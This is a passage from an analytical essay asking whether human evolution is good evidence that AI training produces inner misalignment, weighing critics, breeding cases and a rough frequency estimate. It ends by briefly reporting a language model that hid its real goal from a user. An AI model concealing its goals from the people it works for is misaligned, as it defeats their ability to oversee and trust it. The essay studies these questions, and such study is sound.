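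In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares tests how much people care about fitness by imagining an offer to kill someone and use their atoms to spread their genes. He would refuse, though he would happily agree to die if his atoms went towards everything he values on reflection, partly because he would expect that to include being put back together. Most parents would presumably also refuse to die for genetic fitness, however much they love their children. The human case therefore suggests that people want several things that tend to spread their genes, and want each for its own sake.

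### Genes in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says the book treats the "goal" of genes as making as many copies as possible of a particular molecule, and argues that this confuses two meanings of "gene". A gene can be a stretch of DNA or a unit of inheritance that passes on a trait, and evolution works on the second.

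If selection favoured copies of the DNA molecule itself, we would expect animals to pack several extra copies of their genome into each cell, since DNA takes few resources to make. They generally don't, and human red blood cells discard their nuclei. Selection instead favours passing on traits to new individuals. Many people do want there to be future people like themselves, so on this view humans are somewhat aligned with evolution.

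The biology is right, but it rules out only the oddest-sounding version of the argument, in which people count as misaligned with evolution because they don't care about a molecule. A commenter noted that we can measure how many children people have, and that they have many more than they would by chance but many fewer than they could. The commenter would call an AI with a similar relationship to its training signal inner misaligned.

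The post also suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, because people with other interests built the industrial civilisation that feeds billions. The commenter asked how anyone could define such a claim, let alone measure it, and the author admitted it was the most speculative argument in the post. The argument also has trouble as an account of evolution, because selection can't have kept our desire for children weak to bring about an industrial revolution thousands of generations away.

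These criticisms weaken the book's example more than its conclusion, since Yudkowsky and Soares also expect trouble from methods with no parallel in biology. Another commenter on the post made the underlying argument without mentioning evolution, which is that a low training loss doesn't reveal how a system achieves it. This argument doesn't depend on the human case, but by itself it can't establish how often inner misalignment arises.

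### From one case to a frequency

Even the harshest critics accept that evolution shows something. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* agrees that a process can select for one criterion and produce something with other goals, but says that nothing much stronger follows. A commenter on Cannell's post made the same distinction by setting out three claims about a learning algorithm with reward X:

- The trained model won't necessarily want X.
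- The trained model can't possibly want X.
- If nobody makes a special effort to ensure alignment, the model will fail catastrophically at X with some particular probability.

The commenter thought that nearly everyone accepts the first claim and rejects the second. In the commenter's view, the human case supports both judgements, since most people ignore genetic fitness but someone probably does try to maximise it. The dispute is over the probability in the third claim. The commenter guessed that Soares would put it at about 90%, and suggested about 50% for the kind of AI the commenter expected people to build, but insisted that the answer depends on the learning algorithm.

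A single case can't establish how often training processes produce inner misalignment. Suppose we consider every frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely, then pick one process at random and find that it produced inner misalignment. The probability that the true frequency is below f is now f², so there is a 90% chance that it lies between 22% and 97%. The human case is weaker evidence than this, because evolution was not picked at random from a collection of AI training methods.

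Yudkowsky calls evolution the only case we know about, and he is right if we count only processes that have produced general intelligence. If we also count simpler learners, *The Standard Analogy* mentions several more cases from animal breeding. People have bred loyal dogs. But when they selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. When they selected insects for small populations, the insects evolved to eat larvae rather than to breed less. Each time, selection gave breeders what they measured, and whether they liked the result depended on how well they had chosen the measure.

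The frequency could also be quite different for AI because developers can supply much more feedback. The optimist in the dialogue points out that natural selection measures only how common genes become and doesn't specify behavior, which leaves room for many different drives. A language model has to match billions of examples, which rules out far more. The pessimist answers that training on human approval selects for whatever seems good to people. Both points are reasonable. More feedback rules out more wrong goals, but it can't rule out those that agree with all of it, as the red doors example showed.

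Direct evidence about AI is a better guide to how often inner misalignment arises than any comparison. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with war casualties. Most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, so that is a sensible first guess about the next war, but it would be absurd to use it for the war in Ukraine, where there are direct estimates, even if uncertain. Similarly, evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, when there were no capable AI systems to study. Pope's decision to give more weight to machine-learning results follows the same logic, and it reduces the weight of both evolution and human learning, the comparison he prefers.

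The human case did have an advantage over the early experiments, because people can understand what evolution selected them for and still not want it. Someone who believed that a learner must end up wanting its reward could dismiss the CoinRun agent as too simple to understand what the reward was for, but could not say the same of a biologist who understands genetic fitness and decides to have no children. Language models now provide much of this evidence. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, for example, hid its real goal from a user, so it had evidently learned what people wanted from it.
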